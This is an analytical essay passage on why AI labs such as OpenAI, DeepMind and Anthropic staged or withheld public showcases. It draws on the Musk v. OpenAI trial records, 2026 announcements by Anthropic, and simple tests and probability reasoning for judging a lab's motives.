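Anthropic is a much better comparison, because it wanted to train models as powerful as OpenAI's and needed similar amounts of money. In its March 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety", it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and said it tried to be careful about demonstrations as well as publications. Anthropic released Claude in the same month as the essay, about a year after training it, saying the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

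Anthropic was mostly quiet, but in 2022 its researchers published papers on how they trained helpful and harmless assistants. The papers were nearly the opposite of a showcase, since other researchers could learn the method from them while the public saw very little.

Anthropic still raised large sums, announcing $124 million in May 2021, in a round led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $580 million in April 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud. Both men were already concerned about the dangers of AI, so they did not need a match against a champion to interest them. Few such investors existed, so a lab could hardly have planned on finding one.

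Waiting allowed ChatGPT to become the best-known chatbot. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release it because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had already described such rumors in The Atlantic in 2023, which makes the story more believable. But OpenAI also had other reasons to release a chatbot, such as learning how people would use one before it launched GPT-4.

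Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumored, but it was not about to release it. If Mallaby's account is correct, Anthropic's restraint delayed its own product without giving the world much extra time, because OpenAI acted on a guess. A public promise to hold Claude back for a year might have reassured OpenAI, if OpenAI had believed it, but it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had something worth holding back.

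Rival labs hired from the same small group of researchers, so they were likely to hear something about a quiet lab's work, and what they heard could be more alarming than the truth. This seriously weakens the argument of critics who think one careful lab could have calmed the race by saying nothing.

The episode does not show that Anthropic couldn't afford to stay quiet. On November 19, 2026, it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). By then it had been selling and promoting its models for more than three years, so its success shows only that a lab could recover from about a year of restraint.

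### The same choice in 2026

Eleven days after that stock market debut, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back again. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

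Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Amodei called these "costly delays", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. They may have risen for other reasons, since rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking had been circulating that weekend.

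The delay may have required little sacrifice because it was short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic would continue its other research, though he thought this estimate was slightly low. He expected a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimated that continuing this practice would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two weeks.

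Anthropic was much less restrained about announcing what its models could do. Earlier that month it had launched two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedicine. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic advertised that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It publicized the abilities of even the more restricted version, though it limited who could use it.

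On November 23, a week before Amodei's essay, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations are inherently hard. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques looked similar but Anthropic's result was somewhat stronger.

OpenAI probably had its proof nearly ready when Anthropic's appeared. If it had waited a month, it would have published a weaker version of a known result and lost credit, but a company of its size would hardly have run out of money or researchers. The defense that a lab could not stay quiet is therefore weaker for the labs of 2026 than it was for OpenAI in 2017.

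The labs may be withholding some results. In *Every call*, a humorous post from November 27, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking that would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard many rumors of more dangerous results, which he could not confirm but took seriously because many earlier rumors about the labs' mathematics had been right. A lab that withholds such a result for good reasons still has trouble keeping its rivals from hearing about it.

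Amodei argues that a leading lab can use its position to improve the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab can attract people by publicizing its caution instead of its capabilities.

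Amodei is describing his own company's success, and recruits have a reason to tell a new employer that they admire its principles. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this problem. It also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, although it could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks the leader has more influence.

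### Could private demonstrations have been enough?

A lab that needs money has to convince only a few people, whom it can invite to its office. DeepMind raised its early funding this way. According to Mallaby, Musk's boasting to Larry Page about his investment in DeepMind may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, and Facebook offered even more. OpenAI got large computing discounts from Amazon and Microsoft before it had staged any showcase.

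OpenAI later gave an unusually persuasive private demonstration to Bill Gates, who had preferred in 2019 that Microsoft build its own AI. By his account, he challenged OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass an advanced high school biology exam, which he expected to take two or three years. That September, he watched the model that became GPT-4 answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside expert gave the model's written answers the highest grade. The public did not hear about GPT-4 for another six months.

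In some ways this was a better test than the match against Dendi. Gates chose the task, so OpenAI could not pick one that suited its program, and someone else graded the answers. A skeptical investor could learn more from such a test than from watching a video game on stage.

Private demonstrations did not always work. Harry Shum of Microsoft visited OpenAI and saw no immediate breakthrough. OpenAI had much less to show then than in 2022. A public match could have made its programs look more important, or put pressure on Microsoft by interesting other companies, but it could not have made the programs more capable.

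Private demonstrations would have worked less well for hiring. A lab could show a model to a promising candidate who agreed to keep it secret, but it had to find that person first, and engineers in other fields were harder to find than established experts. Still, the labs could have advertised jobs, paid well and published papers without revealing their strongest results.

Quiet labs also benefited from publicity their founders had received elsewhere. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, so investors already knew what they could build. No one starting a lab in 2015 had that credential. Sutskever had an even more famous record when he left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company raised $1 billion within a few months without a product or public demonstration.

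This is the best argument for OpenAI's early showcases, but it does not show they were necessary. Sutskever was already well known in 2015 for his published research, and OpenAI hired its first 55 people before the Dota matches began. It could probably have relied on papers and private demonstrations for several more years, although it might have grown more slowly and negotiated with Microsoft from a weaker position.

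DeepMind could have stayed quiet more easily, at least after Google bought it. Fame may have helped Hassabis defend his budget, but he could have shown AlphaGo privately to Google's executives, who did not need a televised match to understand it. A private demonstration would not, however, have given him public credit for being the first to beat a champion at Go.

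## Whether the record can show which motive decided

If DeepMind and OpenAI could have stayed quiet for longer, they presumably staged their showcases to gain something. Most of the evidence about what they wanted comes from people with a stake in the answer. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI became public only because its founders fell out and went to court.

### What the lawsuit made public

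When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, both sides began publishing documents that helped their case. Within about a week, OpenAI posted Musk's emails to show that he had backed a for-profit company, as Fortune reported. In January 2026 a much larger batch of Musk's exhibits became public. GeekWire called it "a partial record selected to support his claims". That month OpenAI accused him of cherry-picking from Brockman's journal and published longer extracts that it had selected itself.

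Selective quotation can change what a passage seems to mean. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavor. In the longer notes that OpenAI printed, he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company that was essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's extract from the journal for November 6, 2017 also omits a passage. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* used the same entry to argue that Musk "really does seem to have a point".

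The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day and allowed them to use only documents on lists they had already submitted. The public could therefore see the exhibits shown to the jurors but not the documents that both sides had left out.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had deceived him.

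A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no one had produced a "smoking-gun" document, and quoted the judge as saying that the trial depended on whom the jurors believed. The lawyers had spent two years investigating what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk, and could question the founders under oath. No one made a similar effort to find out why OpenAI put a Dota program on stage.

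Gaps in the exhibits are hard to interpret. The founders' emails contain no plan to use the Dota match to warn officials, but neither side needed such a plan to win its case, so the lawyers might have left one out. Some passages are also blacked out, including one in the published version of Musk's February 2016 email, directly after he says that OpenAI needs a notable result to impress talented people.

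The most trustworthy remarks about showcases are probably those that became public by accident. For example, Brockman hoped that a robot hand and five-player Dota would transform fundraising. His remark comes just after a sentence that Musk's lawyers had quoted for another purpose. OpenAI reprinted Brockman's remark while defending itself against a charge of lying about its structure, which had little to do with showcases.

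Microsoft's emails are better evidence of how the showcases affected a possible backer than of why OpenAI staged them. Eric Horvitz, who guessed that the Dota work was meant as a warning, had at least talked with Brockman on Skype. He had suggested working on AI that would extend human intellect, but sensed little interest.

### DeepMind's thinner record

DeepMind has had no comparable release of internal documents. Hassabis's 2016 warning to Musk about openness became public from Musk's side, through the OpenAI dispute. The planning notes for the Lee Sedol match show how DeepMind's staff meant to present the match, but not why the company's leaders wanted to hold it.

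Much of the rest comes from Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*. According to the description by its publisher, Penguin, he had "unprecedented access" to Hassabis and DeepMind for three years. He also interviewed people with reasons to disagree with Hassabis. The Wire mentions more than a hundred sources, including Mustafa Suleyman, Hassabis's estranged co-founder. Mallaby can use these interviews to correct Hassabis's account of events, but he has to rely heavily on Hassabis's memory for his private reasons for wanting the Lee match. When Hassabis gave that account, he already knew that AlphaGo had made him famous and that AlphaFold had worked.

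Clear facts can still fit more than one motive. The *Book review* of the biography interprets Hassabis's willingness to give up control to Google as a choice to be a scientist rather than "Ender", the boy commander in a science fiction novel. But it also notes that he disliked raising money, which might have been reason enough to sell. He made $136 million from the sale, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. So by the time of his lab's most famous showcase, he had less personal need than Brockman to make his lab look valuable, though he could still have wanted a bigger budget or more prestige.

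The difference between the two records makes DeepMind look purer than it may have been. OpenAI's announcements about Dota show that it was proud of its research and wanted job applicants, but not that Brockman expected the program to make fundraising easier. DeepMind's leaders may have written similar things about Google's executives. Even accurate announcements are poor evidence of motives, because a lab can choose which of its true reasons to give. OpenAI's founders, for example, publicly defended openness as good for the world while privately valuing it for recruitment.

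### Four things outsiders can check

A lab can adjust its explanations after the fact more easily than its actions. Outsiders can check when it held a showcase, whom it tried to reach, what it withheld and what it did with the project afterward.

A lab that wanted money would probably hold a showcase shortly before or during talks with funders. A lab with a scientific motive would wait until the program worked or a journal was ready to publish the results, while one that wanted prestige would hurry if a rival was close. A lab that wanted to warn officials would choose a time when they were about to make a decision. One that wanted to recruit could choose almost any date.

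Timing is weak evidence for OpenAI because it was so often looking for money. It was in funding talks or announcing a deal in August 2017, January 2018, December 2018, March 2019 and July 2019. Of the 36 months from January 2017 to December 2019, 26 fall within three months of one of these dates. A showcase in a randomly chosen month would therefore have had a 72 percent chance of looking like a pitch to funders. Bayes' rule shows how little such a coincidence should change anyone's mind:

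odds afterward = odds beforehand × (chance of the timing if money was the motive ÷ chance if it was not)

Suppose a lab that wanted money would always choose one of those 26 months, and a lab with other motives would choose at random. A showcase in one of those months then raises the odds that money was the motive by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4. Someone who began by thinking this 50 percent likely should move only to 58 percent.

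The choice of audience can be more revealing. A lab would naturally address researchers and engineers to recruit them, specialists who can check the result to advance science, officials to warn of a danger, and the people who would use the system to prove its benefit. For publicity, it would want the largest crowd available. But a lab can also use a large crowd to reach a few important people, as OpenAI may have done on the night of the Dendi match, when Microsoft's chief executive congratulated it.

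What a lab withholds should also depend on its motive. Scientists have a reason to publish their method because others cannot check their work without it. A lab that wants to recruit people who care about credit also has a reason to publish. A lab that hopes to sell the system would rather keep the method secret. A lab trying to warn people should describe the danger but withhold details that would help someone cause harm. A lab that wants to look impressive will leave out its program's failures and any advantages the program had.

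Once the headlines fade, a lab that wanted only attention has little reason to continue. A lab interested in the science would try a harder version of the problem, one that wanted to help people would keep the system available to them, one that wanted to warn officials would keep talking to them, and one with commercial aims would look for a product.

The table applies these tests to four showcases. A question mark means that important evidence is missing.

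| | AlphaGo | Dota 2 | GPT-2 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Nature paper, hours after Facebook's post (?) | Annual championship, as for-profit talks began | After Google's blog post, before the capped-profit company (?) | Date set by CASP |
| Audience | Go fans and world press (?) | Gamers and press (?) | Selected journalists, researchers, governments | CASP's judges, then press |
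| Withheld | Win over Fan, for three months; code | One-hero limit, at first | Full model, for nine months | Full method and code, for over seven months (?) |
| Afterward | Chess and shogi | Five-player game, then retirement | Full release, then a larger model for sale | Free database, then a drug company |

For AlphaGo, it is unclear what Google was deciding about DeepMind's budget in early 2016, or whether DeepMind hoped to impress Google's executives as well as the public. It is also unclear whether OpenAI invited possible funders to watch the Dendi match, or how much its upcoming search for investors affected the timing of GPT-2's announcement. DeepMind has not explained why it announced AlphaFold 2 before it was ready to publish the method.

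The tests can point to different motives for a single project. DeepMind's delay in explaining AlphaFold 2 fits a desire for prestige better than a desire to help biologists, but the free database fits the desire to help much better. The timing is little evidence of either motive, since CASP's organizers chose the year.

The end of the Dota project is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that a scientific plan and a fundraising plan could have ended with the same match. OpenAI retired the program three months before Microsoft invested, as it might have done if it had staged the matches to attract funding and no longer needed them. But Altman had been planning since at least December 2018 to finish with a final tournament.

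A lab's later conduct is also imperfect evidence of what it wanted at the start, because people change their plans when something succeeds. DeepMind may have meant all along to try AlphaGo's method on other games, or it may have become more ambitious after the method worked well.

### Several motives at once

A lab can hold one match to attract recruits, impress funders and teach its researchers something. A motive was decisive if the lab would have canceled the match without it, but often there is no single decisive motive.

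Suppose a lab counts the effort of staging a match as 5 points, and values hiring, money and prestige at 3 points each, for a total benefit of 9. Removing any one motive lowers the benefit to 6, and the lab still goes ahead, so no single motive is decisive. If the effort counts as 8 points instead, removing any one motive cancels the match, so each motive is decisive. An outsider who knew every motive but not how strongly the lab felt about each could not tell these cases apart.

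Different people in the same lab may also want different things. Horvitz and Shum made different guesses about the motive for the Dota project, and both could have been right because they were writing about different people. In the emails that PC Gamer published, Horvitz was writing about Musk's wish to raise concern and Shum about Altman's interest in beating champions. Brockman, who led the project, had other reasons.

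The most useful evidence comes from occasions when motives conflict and a lab has to choose. Microsoft's staff disliked contests between people and machines, so a lab that cared only about Microsoft's money should have welcomed Horvitz's idea of AI that worked with people. Brockman's apparent lack of interest suggests that OpenAI had some other reason for wanting to beat champions. However, Horvitz was suggesting a research direction, not offering to fund it. When money was at stake, Altman did try to please Microsoft by proposing a partnership with Xbox.

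### Beliefs that suit the people who hold them

Private documents can show that somebody was not lying to the public, but people also deceive themselves. OpenAI's founders believed that a careful lab needed to stay ahead of Google. If they were right, the showcases that helped OpenAI grow benefited humanity as well as the founders. They may have reached their belief by honest reasoning, but they had a strong incentive not to look for mistakes in it.

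Brockman's journal shows how mixed a person's reasons can be even in private. On November 6 he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Within days, according to Roytburg, he added that it would be "nice to be making the billions". Nothing suggests that only one of these remarks was sincere.

While reporting her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao concluded that many people who talk of AI bringing utopia or extinction are sincere. She told Big Think that she had at first taken such talk to be "simply rhetoric" that helped companies gain power. Then she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI going rogue within a couple of years and killing everyone they loved.

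Hao still thinks the talk gives companies an excuse to keep tight control of AI. She believes that people at OpenAI came to hold these views partly because everyone around them did, and compares them to the mythmakers in the novel *Dune* who end up believing their own myths. A belief can be useful to a company and still be sincere, so showing that a warning brought OpenAI attention does not prove that its staff were pretending.

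Her view of the founders changed in the opposite direction. At first she assumed that OpenAI began with good intentions and lost its way, but she later decided that its founders had wanted dominance all along and had found "a really good story" about why this was right. She may be too harsh, since the founders could easily have both wanted to win and feared what Google might do. She also saw some people's beliefs change dramatically after they joined OpenAI, so what employees told her years later is a poor guide to what the founders believed when they put the Dota program on stage in 2017.
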